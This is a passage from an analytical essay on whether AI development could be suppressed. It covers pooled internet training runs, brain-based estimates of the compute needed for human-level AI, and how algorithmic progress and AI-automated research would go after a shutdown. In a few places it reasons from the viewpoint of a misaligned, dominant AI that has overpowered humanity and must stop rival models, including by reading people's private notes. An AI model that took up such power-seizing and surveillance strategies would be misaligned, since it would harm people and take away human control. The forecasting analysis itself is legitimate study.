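Participants can also send less in each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This was 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. Each participant saved the changes it left out and added them to the next round, so most were eventually sent. An exchange took about 70 seconds on connections of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

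The internet-trained model was competitive with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on several other tests. Meta's model was trained on almost twice as much text. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic thought people would have enjoyed the internet-trained model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might look old-fashioned in 2026.

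By the six-operations rule, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly five years of work for one server with eight H100s. Anyone with at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster Nvidia chips than the H100, could join. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with no more than 20 at a time. They therefore owned or rented servers, and the method would not have worked on a home computer, which could not hold a copy of the model.

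Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes this in a press release, where it claims to have trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025. It said it was starting a new, public version of that run.

Splitting a model across machines lets smaller machines help train it. Avraham and colleagues built a system that divides the model into seven successive stages, and each machine holds only one. Each piece of text passes through one machine at every stage, and the corrections travel back the same way. The developers compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold, and machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5% of their parameters every 20 training steps.

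They used this system to train Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days in May and June 2026. Each of the 330 outside machines that contributed needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The network achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, and the loss stayed close to that of a conventionally trained reference model.

The run used only 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s could do in under four months. The hardware was also less typical of homes than the description "predominantly consumer GPUs" implies. Of the outside machines, 55% had gaming cards and the rest had professional cards. Half of the machines had more than about 500 gigabytes of main memory, which is unusual in a home. Pluralis, the company running the project, supplied 44 machines, alongside about 60 outside ones at any moment, and its machines did all the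 work on the first and last stages.

The project had more demand than places, but it received join requests from only 612 internet addresses, of which it admitted 208. At its 63% efficiency, about 160 gaming cards running all year would match one server with eight H100s. A few hundred enthusiasts could therefore supply as much computing power as one small firm, if they were willing to take part for the whole year.

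Pooling hardware works better for one part of post-training than for pre-training. When a model learns reasoning by trial and error, most of the computing goes into generating attempted solutions, which separate machines can do without constant communication. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect, a company that organises pooled training runs, used more than 800 machines to improve an open model with 32 billion parameters this way. The machines generating solutions did four times as much computing as those updating the model. If further training of an open model could produce a dangerous capability, a loose network might reach it sooner that way than by starting with pre-training.

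Training runs over the internet started tiny but have grown very fast. In an early example described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), volunteers took 22 days to finish a run that would have kept a server of eight older Nvidia chips busy for more than three months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20× a year, compared with 5× a year for the leading laboratories. In December 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs anywhere. They also haven't been shown to be cheap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, finds the results promising mainly for models of a few billion parameters and notes that projects seldom report their total cost.

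Epoch doubts that the growth can last long enough for internet runs to catch up this decade, mainly because people would have to supply the chips. It looked at how large other voluntary networks have become. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners earn an income from their machines, which can't train AI models.

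A network the size of Folding@home at its peak could perform the assumed first dangerous run once the computation required had fallen fiftyfold. That would take about ten years if algorithmic efficiency improves 1.5× a year, and under four if it improves 3× a year. If spreading the work over so many machines wastes five-sixths of the computation, as Epoch's extrapolation suggests, the waits become about 14 and 5 years. For a single gaming card, they are 34 and 13 years.

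## How low the requirement could fall

All of these waits assume that the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling until the hardware can supply it. If it stops falling at 10^25 FLOP, a gaming card will never be enough, and suppression would never have to extend to most computer owners.

### Why the fall has to end

Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, and for a few tasks mathematicians have worked out how much. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so no other method of sorting by comparisons could reduce the worst-case number by more than about 3%.

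There is no such proof for training an AI, so nobody knows the minimum, but the requirement cannot keep falling steeply forever. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites OpenAI measurements in which the compute needed to reach a given skill level at the computer game Dota halved every 25 days. A year at that rate would cut the requirement 25,000-fold. Forethought notes that the measurements were rough and covered a short period.

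The same report describes a survey of algorithms from across computer science. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the algorithm families had seen basically no efficiency gains over several decades. Around a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Training methods have clearly been improving so far, but a method can improve quickly for a decade and then reach the minimum computation it needs.

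### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything a human can, so researchers have used it as evidence of how much computation is enough. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought that 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, was more likely than not enough given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

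The plausible range comes from counting signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. On the estimates Carlsmith preferred, each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. A simple model of what one arriving spike does takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to cover complications such as learning:

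low end: 10^13 spikes × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP per second

high end: 10^15 spikes × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP per second

He also estimated the computation needed to model whether each neuron fires. Published models use between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron, which across 10^11 neurons gives the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Other methods gave a wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals use far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

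Physics also suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If one FLOP can do the work of at least one erased bit, 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second is enough. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, because the brain need not compute the way digital chips do.

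All of these figures estimate how much computation is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compared making such estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the old bridge took 100,000 bricks, that many will be enough for a new one, but a better design might need far fewer. He saw several reasons to think the brain is inefficient: neurons are noisy and redundant, and evolution had to keep the brain small and low in energy use, with no chance to redesign it from scratch. Paul Christiano, whom he consulted, expected the brain to do at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible.

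Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts, but his own training is in philosophy, and he stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### From a lifetime to a training run

Carlsmith's figure is for the compute needed to run a human-level system, but how far suppression must reach also depends on the compute needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, linked the two in a report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and made six guesses about how much compute had gone into "training" it. One of them, the *lifetime anchor*, counts all the computation a brain does from birth to age 32.

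Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time. At the hardware speeds used earlier, ten servers with eight H100s each, or about 1,000 gaming cards, could do that in a year. The brain's speed is uncertain by at least a factor of 100 in either direction, and the total changes in proportion. The last column uses the rough guesses about owners from the previous section.

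| Brain's computation, FLOP per second | Lifetime total, FLOP | Eight-H100 servers for a year | Gaming cards for a year | Owners with that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 0.1 | 10 | tens of thousands or more |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 10 | 1,000 | thousands |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1,000 | 100,000 | hundreds |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10 million | 1 billion | none |

If Carlsmith's central figure is correct, a project with the right software could train a human-level system on hardware that thousands of organisations own. If the first dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP and the requirement halves every year, it would fall to his central figure in ten years and to the bottom of his range in about 17.

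Even at the bottom of the range, one gaming card would need ten years. Most computers have no such card. A laptop without one might perform 10^12 FLOP per second, so about 800 of them would need a year. The brain is therefore evidence that the requirement can fall to a level that universities and small firms could meet. Showing that most computer owners could meet it would take further argument.

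Cotra expected the requirement to be higher than 10^24 FLOP. Her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28, partly because the machines people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. But she was estimating the requirement with 2020 algorithms. Anyone trying to suppress AI development has to account for decades of improvement after the first model, and the unadjusted 10^24 is more useful for that purpose.

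### What evolution contributed

A lifetime count leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn brain. Cotra's *evolution anchor* includes them. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed this anchor in 2023, describe it as an estimate of the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. Cotra's figure was around 10^41 FLOP, which would take all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 about 500 billion years. If a small project had to repeat that computation, the requirement would never fall within its reach.

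There is good reason to think that training an AI would not require as much computation as evolution's 10^41 FLOP. Evolution passes on its results through the genome, which has about three billion letters and would fit in 750 megabytes. The compressed weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up almost 500 times as much. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from learning during life. Evolution supplied the learning method and some built-in drives, so its computation looks more like research than training. Researchers might find a comparable method with much less computation, for instance by studying brains, and everyone could then use it. Suppression might still prevent them from finding it.

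### Memory and communication

Memory could raise the number of chips needed. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Carlsmith calculated that matching this would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, the Nvidia chip he used for comparison. It would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, which have more memory, whereas 80 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. If a human-level model needed as much memory as the brain has, a group would need at least 1,250 H100s, which could finish the training in a little over three weeks. That would reduce the number of organisations that own enough chips, perhaps from thousands to hundreds.

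A model probably doesn't need that much. DeepSeek-R1 has fewer than a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and it can recall far more facts than any person, though it falls well short of people in other ways. Programmers can also save memory by using more FLOP. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in a brain simulation, so his program recomputed them at every step.

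Chips compare much better with the brain on communication. By Christiano's rough estimate, which Carlsmith did not check, a V100 exchanges about 10^12 bytes per second with its own memory, ten times as much as nearby neurons exchange with each other. It can send 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to other chips, compared with about 10^9 sent across the brain. A home internet connection uploads far less than either, so a thousand gaming cards in separate homes would face the same delays as other pooled training.

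### Human ability as the threshold

The lifetime count is for a system that can do whatever a person can, but a narrower system might also be dangerous. A program that finds flaws in software or designs pathogens doesn't need to see, walk or recognise faces. Leaving out vision alone would not save much, since Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex contains only 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Larger savings would have to come from teaching the system much less than a person learns, and nobody has a good estimate of how much less would be enough.

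Human-level ability, on the other hand, may be far too little against a dominant AI. Hardware that fits 32 years of brain activity into one year of training can then run about 32 copies of the result at human speed. On the same assumptions, a suppressor with 16 million H100s could run more than six million copies. A rival would need to be much more capable than a human, or get many more chips, before it could threaten that suppressor. In that case, the table would understate the training compute needed to pose a threat, by an amount that depends on how much harder superhuman ability is to reach.

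For a government without advanced AI of its own, the threshold that matters is probably lower.

### A brain-like method on one gaming card

Steven Byrnes expects the requirement to fall much further than the trend in language models implies, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that an AI with human ability and speed will need roughly one consumer gaming card, both to train and to run. He put the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. The largest runs that year took roughly 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, at or just below the bottom of the range in the table.

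Byrnes starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all use more or less the same learning method and begin life in a random state. The design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people used this one design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists that nobody has discovered. He sees no reason why its compute requirement should resemble that of language models, since even the Transformer and the LSTM gain from extra compute at different rates.

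The brain's existence supports the claim that a better method is possible, but it gives much less support to the estimate that one gaming card would be enough. Byrnes did not defend that estimate in the essay, instead referring readers to his earlier writing. It rests on his views about which computations the brain performs. He acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortex disagree with each other, and that simulations based on them have no practical uses despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where people stand to make a lot of money, though he notes that wheeled suitcases took surprisingly long to appear.

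He expects AI of this kind to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years, and to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years. Training would take perhaps a couple of weeks, and performing 10^21 FLOP in two weeks takes about 26 cards.

Once the method was known, he thought, tens of thousands of groups would probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Far more people than that own a gaming card, but presumably few of them would have the skill. The smaller number would not help a suppressor much, since these groups would have the same hardware as millions of ordinary owners. Byrnes thinks it helps governments only marginally to know where the large data centres are and what they run.

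### How much room today's methods have

Byrnes thinks today's methods have much less room to improve. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes an old disagreement. One school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, thinks that researchers who set out to do something with machine learning quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing it with their data and hardware. The other thinks that thousands of person-years of small improvements can add up to efficiency gains of many powers of ten.

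Byrnes leans towards the first view because learning algorithms have improved little since the Transformer. Storing numbers in fewer bits also saves compute, but each number needs at least one bit.

Anyone who agrees with him about today's methods but doubts that a brain-like one is coming should expect the requirement to stop falling while it is still high. Suppose a dangerous language model takes 10^27 FLOP, and better algorithms and data can save only another factor of 100. The requirement would then stop at 10^25 FLOP, or about 800 H100s running for a year, and suppression would only have to reach the owners of fairly large clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found small gains at small scale, which is consistent with this view. Forethought treats that pattern as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

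Forethought has also published the most explicit estimates of how much software could improve. One starts from an AI that can do all the work of AI research and took 10^28 FLOP to train. Forethought estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, which would lower the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, the same as the lifetime count. It then adds possible gains beyond human learning, from better data and better learning algorithms, for a total of 6 to 16 powers of ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could improve by about 12 powers of ten, possibly more. Better chips would add about 2 with current technology, and about 6 in all if engineers approached the physical limit on the energy that computation takes. Closing the chip factories would therefore not prevent most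 of the possible improvement.

The upper figures can't describe reductions in the compute needed to train anything like today's models. Sixteen powers of ten below 10^28 FLOP is 10^12 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a millisecond. That is enough to train a model of a billion parameters on fewer than 200 tokens. Either the design would have to be utterly unlike a language model, or much of the gain would come as greater ability instead of lower compute use. The estimates of these limits also don't account for whether humans could reach them, and Forethought's wider scenario involves far more automated researchers than there are human researchers today, which a hidden project would not have.

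An efficiency gain of six powers of ten, the low end of the range, would reduce the requirement to 10^22 FLOP, ten times what one gaming card performs in a year. Training on a single card would take a gain of seven powers of ten, and training on an ordinary laptop would take nine. The brain is evidence that about four powers of ten are possible. Forethought says its estimate of the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork.

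## Whether efficiency would keep improving under suppression

Judging by the human brain, better methods could cut the compute needed for human-level AI by several powers of ten, but somebody would still have to find those methods. Every published rate of improvement comes from years in which AI companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and trained larger models than the year before. Closing the companies would end most of that growth at once, so the measured trend is not a reliable forecast of progress after a shutdown.

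### What a smaller field could achieve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats algorithmic progress as something companies produce from several inputs. Researchers think of ideas and judge the results. They need compute for experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that help them. Companies then use training runs and data to turn the better methods into more capable models.

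These inputs have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Closing the companies would end the salaries, most of the experiments and the spending on data.

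Economists define the *return to research*, r, so that doubling all the research ever done on a problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 for AI, because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. If efficiency has instead improved 10× a year, as Ho guesses, the same rough method gives r = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

When effort triples every year, all past research adds up to only about eleven months of work at the current pace. Suppose that a share s of today's effort survives the shutdown and then stays constant. After t years, efficiency has improved by

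gain = (1 + s × t × ln 3)^r

The table gives the gain over ten years.

| Research effort after the shutdown | If efficiency has been improving 3× a year (r = 1) | If it has been improving 10× a year (r = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling, as now | 59,000× | 10 billion× |
| Stays at today's level | 12× | 180× |
| Falls to a tenth | 2.1× | 4.7× |
| Falls to a hundredth | 1.1× | 1.2× |

On these assumptions, efficiency would fall far behind the trend even if the field kept all its researchers and chips but stopped growing. With a tenth of the field, efficiency would improve by 1.08× to 1.17× a year.

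The formula is crude because it assumes that r stays constant and that a tenth of the effort does a tenth of the work, whereas the best tenth of researchers probably do much more than that. The result depends less on how fast effort has been growing. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the gain from a tenth of the effort would be 2.3× instead of 2.1×. Ho argues in his essay for Epoch AI that existing estimates of r are too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. A lower r would make progress after a shutdown even slower.

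### What past ideas cost to develop

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how much compute people had used to make past discoveries. Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones when they were released and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper and added them up. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the hardware.

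The table shows some of his figures, with the time that a server with eight H100s would need at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the original paper | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the Transformer's main calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
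| Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 14 months |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | nearly 4 years |

Nine of the 36 discoveries took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of those nine are faster ways of doing a mathematically identical calculation, so their developers could check them without training a whole model. Several of the nine needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One, a method of splitting a model across many chips, used equipment equivalent to about 480 H100s. A small project doesn't need that kind of discovery, because it has no large cluster to split a model across.

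Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a cap on compute. Either a cap on total operations at GPT-2's training compute (around 2 × 10^21 FLOP) or a cap on hardware at eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thought the same of American export controls, since rival countries probably already have enough chips for this sort of research.

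The half of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are mostly the older ones. In Barnett's list, 13 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 used less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and none of the eight from 2024 did. Excluding nine innovations that used almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.4×). The speed of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Chips became only about 1.3× more cost-effective each year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends last until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress.

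This growth could mean that the easy ideas are running out, or only that researchers use whatever hardware they have, since someone with 10,000 chips has little reason to check whether 100 would be enough. Barnett found that the papers written with faster hardware also used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation.

The hardware figures are less complete than the figures for total operations. Barnett found them for 23 of the innovations, and ten of the other 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP. If those ten also needed large clusters, a cap of eight H100s would have blocked more innovations than the known cases suggest. However, researchers under a hardware cap can run experiments for longer.

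Barnett warned that published papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. His figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute people used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have managed with less. Many papers also test an idea only at small scale, and other people later use more compute to show that it still works in a large model. His figures also exclude post-training, innovations that companies keep secret, and the compute behind the earlier work that each idea builds on.

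He also counted every innovation equally, giving a minor change to a network's arithmetic the same weight as the Transformer. Half of the innovations could therefore account for nearly all the gains or almost none.

### If the gains appear only in large runs

The argument that progress would stop relies on scale-dependent gains, to which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement up to 2023. If better methods help mainly in ever larger training runs, progress should slow sharply when the large runs end, however many people keep working on algorithms.

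An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version as a formula. The usual assumption is that capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A multiplied by the training compute T, so either can make up for the other. The extreme version is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise C only while A is smaller than T. Once A equals T, further improvements have no effect until somebody trains with more compute. If a ban held T constant, C would stop rising at T², no matter how many talented researchers worked on algorithms.

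Researchers also learn from large runs which ideas work. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho also points out that teaching a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason by trial and error would probably have been a waste of time. A researcher restricted to small models might have tested the idea and reasonably given up.

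Barnett's table weakens part of this argument. The Transformer produced the largest of the scale-dependent gains, yet developing it took less compute than a single server provides in a working day. The Chinchilla experiments would have taken the same server a year. A suppressed field could therefore still discover ideas like the Transformer, but it would have more trouble recognising their value, and small projects could not get the full benefit.

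A shortage of compute might also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies building ever larger data centres paid for them. If nobody could get more compute, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett makes the same point and adds that researchers would stop unpromising experiments sooner.

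The nanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a test, because its contributors look for efficiency gains on a very small run. But they took or adapted most of their techniques from outside the speedrun, and their own ideas produced only a 1.6× gain in nearly two years. A suppressed field would have to rely mainly on its own ideas.

Scarcity would probably redirect research, but a field with a tenth of the people is unlikely to match the 1.5× a year that small runs gained when they could draw on ideas from the whole industry. A rate between 1.1× and 1.5× seems more plausible. At 1.2× a year, the compute needed would take 50 years to fall ten-thousandfold, from the assumed 10^27 FLOP to what one server performs in a year. The range is a judgement based on a crude formula and one hobby project. A breakthrough of the kind Steven Byrnes expects could push the rate above it, because his brain-like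 method wouldn't depend on large clusters.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Suppression cannot erase what people already know. The methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are public in enough detail for Barnett to trace each one. Copies of the papers, training software and large text collections exist all over the world, and a project can use them without making new discoveries.

This backlog would help a beginner a lot, as the speedrun's rapid early gains showed, but it would help an experienced team much less because such a team already uses the published techniques.

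Thousands of people would also leave the closed companies knowing unpublished methods. If they passed on even part of the 60-fold advantage over small developers that Mertens and colleagues found at Microsoft, small projects could gain more than they would from a decade of new research at 1.2× a year, or about 6×. But this would be a one-time gain. People's practical skills would also fade without large models to work on, and after twenty years many would have retired.

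After a shutdown, the compute that small projects need would probably fall quickly for a few years as existing knowledge spread, and then much more slowly. In those first few years, the measured trend might be roughly right for projects that started far behind. A government that waited for a decade of successful suppression before relaxing its controls would be safer than the trend implies.

### AI systems that do the research

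Models that survive a shutdown could change this outlook, because they might replace the missing researchers. By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work at the leading laboratories. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also compared how well its staff and its AI model, Claude, decided what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. In September Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make that assessment.

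Much of the debate is about whether the process can feed itself. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each new improvement is harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call progress *self-sustaining* if it would keep accelerating with no additional people or training compute. They derived this condition:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between compute and index scores, and means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. If r is 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

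Cunningham and colleagues estimated u from the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but by April 2026 engineers at Anthropic thought it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect u to rise.

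The result could easily go the other way. If efficiency has been improving 10× a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. But if the true productivity gain was 1.4×, the low end of a range that technical workers gave in a METR survey, u is only 2% and the loop is about seven times too weak. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, separately estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were also sceptical. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, they found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

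Newer evidence contradicts Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to staff and internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in its November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

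The evidence for this is hard to check because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. METR's measure covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and it may overstate the general improvement. METR gave very little weight to polls in which employees thought that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, which matters most to a suppressor because an assistant multiplies the work of the people who use it. The staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving the research, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. If a hundredth of the field survived and AI doubled the output of those who remained, they would do a fiftieth of the field's former work. The formula above then gives a gain of 1.2× in ten years at r = 1, hardly more than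 without AI.

A model that could do the research on its own would solve a hidden project's shortage of researchers but not its shortage of chips. A project with one server would have eight H100s, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That server would have to both run the AI researchers and train the small models they wanted to test. Whether many clever researchers can make up for so few experiments is one of the main open questions. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer it using AI companies' spending, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

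The speedrun provides some evidence. METR had AI agents, which work through a task on their own, try to speed up the training code, and compared their progress with what human work would achieve for the same money. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Humans kept finding improvements at a steadier cost. This was one task, and METR plotted the agents' progress from a single run. Newer models may get further.

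Forethought is more optimistic about research on a fixed stock of chips. It argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a group could run more experiments on the same hardware, and AI progress might keep accelerating without new chips. Its argument begins with a company that can run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. A hidden server could run only a small fraction as many, and progress would start much more slowly. If the feedback loop were self-sustaining on such hardware, the slow start would eventually stop mattering, and the suppressor could not rely on the calculation for a smaller field.

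The effect of a shutdown therefore also depends on its date. Before AI systems can do research alone, closing the industry removes most of the labour behind algorithmic progress. Afterwards, anyone who keeps a copy of such a system can use it to continue the research, so the suppressor has to control the chips. A misaligned AI that has overpowered humanity would almost by definition be acting after that point, and would have to be very sure that no comparable model survived, whereas an early ban by governments could leave only models that still need skilled people.

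### Restricting the research itself

A suppressor could also target researchers. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the news site Transformer, Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses that only "double digits" of top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations today. If he is right, a suppressor might slow progress a great deal by stopping fewer than a hundred people, and a government might do that by offering them generous pensions to quit.

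Davidson's number doesn't rule out others taking their places. Barnett's 36 innovations came from organisations in seven countries, including China, Germany and Singapore, so a ban would need the cooperation of several governments. Companies developed 29 and universities seven. The universities' research used less compute, with six of their seven ideas taking less than 10^21 FLOP, or under four days' work for one server. Closing every AI company but leaving computer science departments alone would still leave a source of useful ideas, though a smaller one.

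Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others because they target activities that are public or leave financial records. Governments could stop funding the research, forbid companies to employ people to do it, and ban journals and conferences from publishing the results. A ban on publication would also slow the people who ignored it, because each group would have to repeat the others' work. Companies already withhold some results for a related reason. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

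Proving that nobody is doing the research privately is far harder. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, but one server could run the experiments behind the Transformer in an afternoon, and an inspector couldn't tell them from ordinary scientific computing by their power use. A researcher can also work out an idea on paper and test it years later. Much of the knowledge is also general, so someone who improves the training of a weather-forecasting model may unintentionally improve the training of language models.

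Even with Anthropic's cooperation, nearly three months, internal data and staff interviews, METR couldn't determine whether the company's research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. An inspector who had to rely on companies' own reports would have known less, and a group hiding its research would not produce such reports.

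Barnett wants governments to combine limits on compute with legal restrictions, since limits alone would leave much research possible. A legal ban would be useful even if some people evaded it. If it reduced the surviving effort from a tenth of today's to a hundredth, the formula gives a ten-year gain of 1.1× instead of 2.1× at r = 1, and 1.2× instead of 4.7× at r = 2.1. That would lower the chance that anyone's hardware became sufficient within a few decades, but one person could still make a lucky discovery. To come much closer to ruling that out, a government would have to read private notes and messages. A dominant AI could read far more of them than a government could, at least where people still wrote on computers.

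## Which projects a suppressor would have to stop

Even with very few researchers left, the compute needed for a dangerous model would probably keep falling slowly. A small project might eventually train a model as capable as the one that prompted the suppression. By then the suppressor might have far better models of its own, and the small project might be no threat to it.

### Why the largest owners stay ahead

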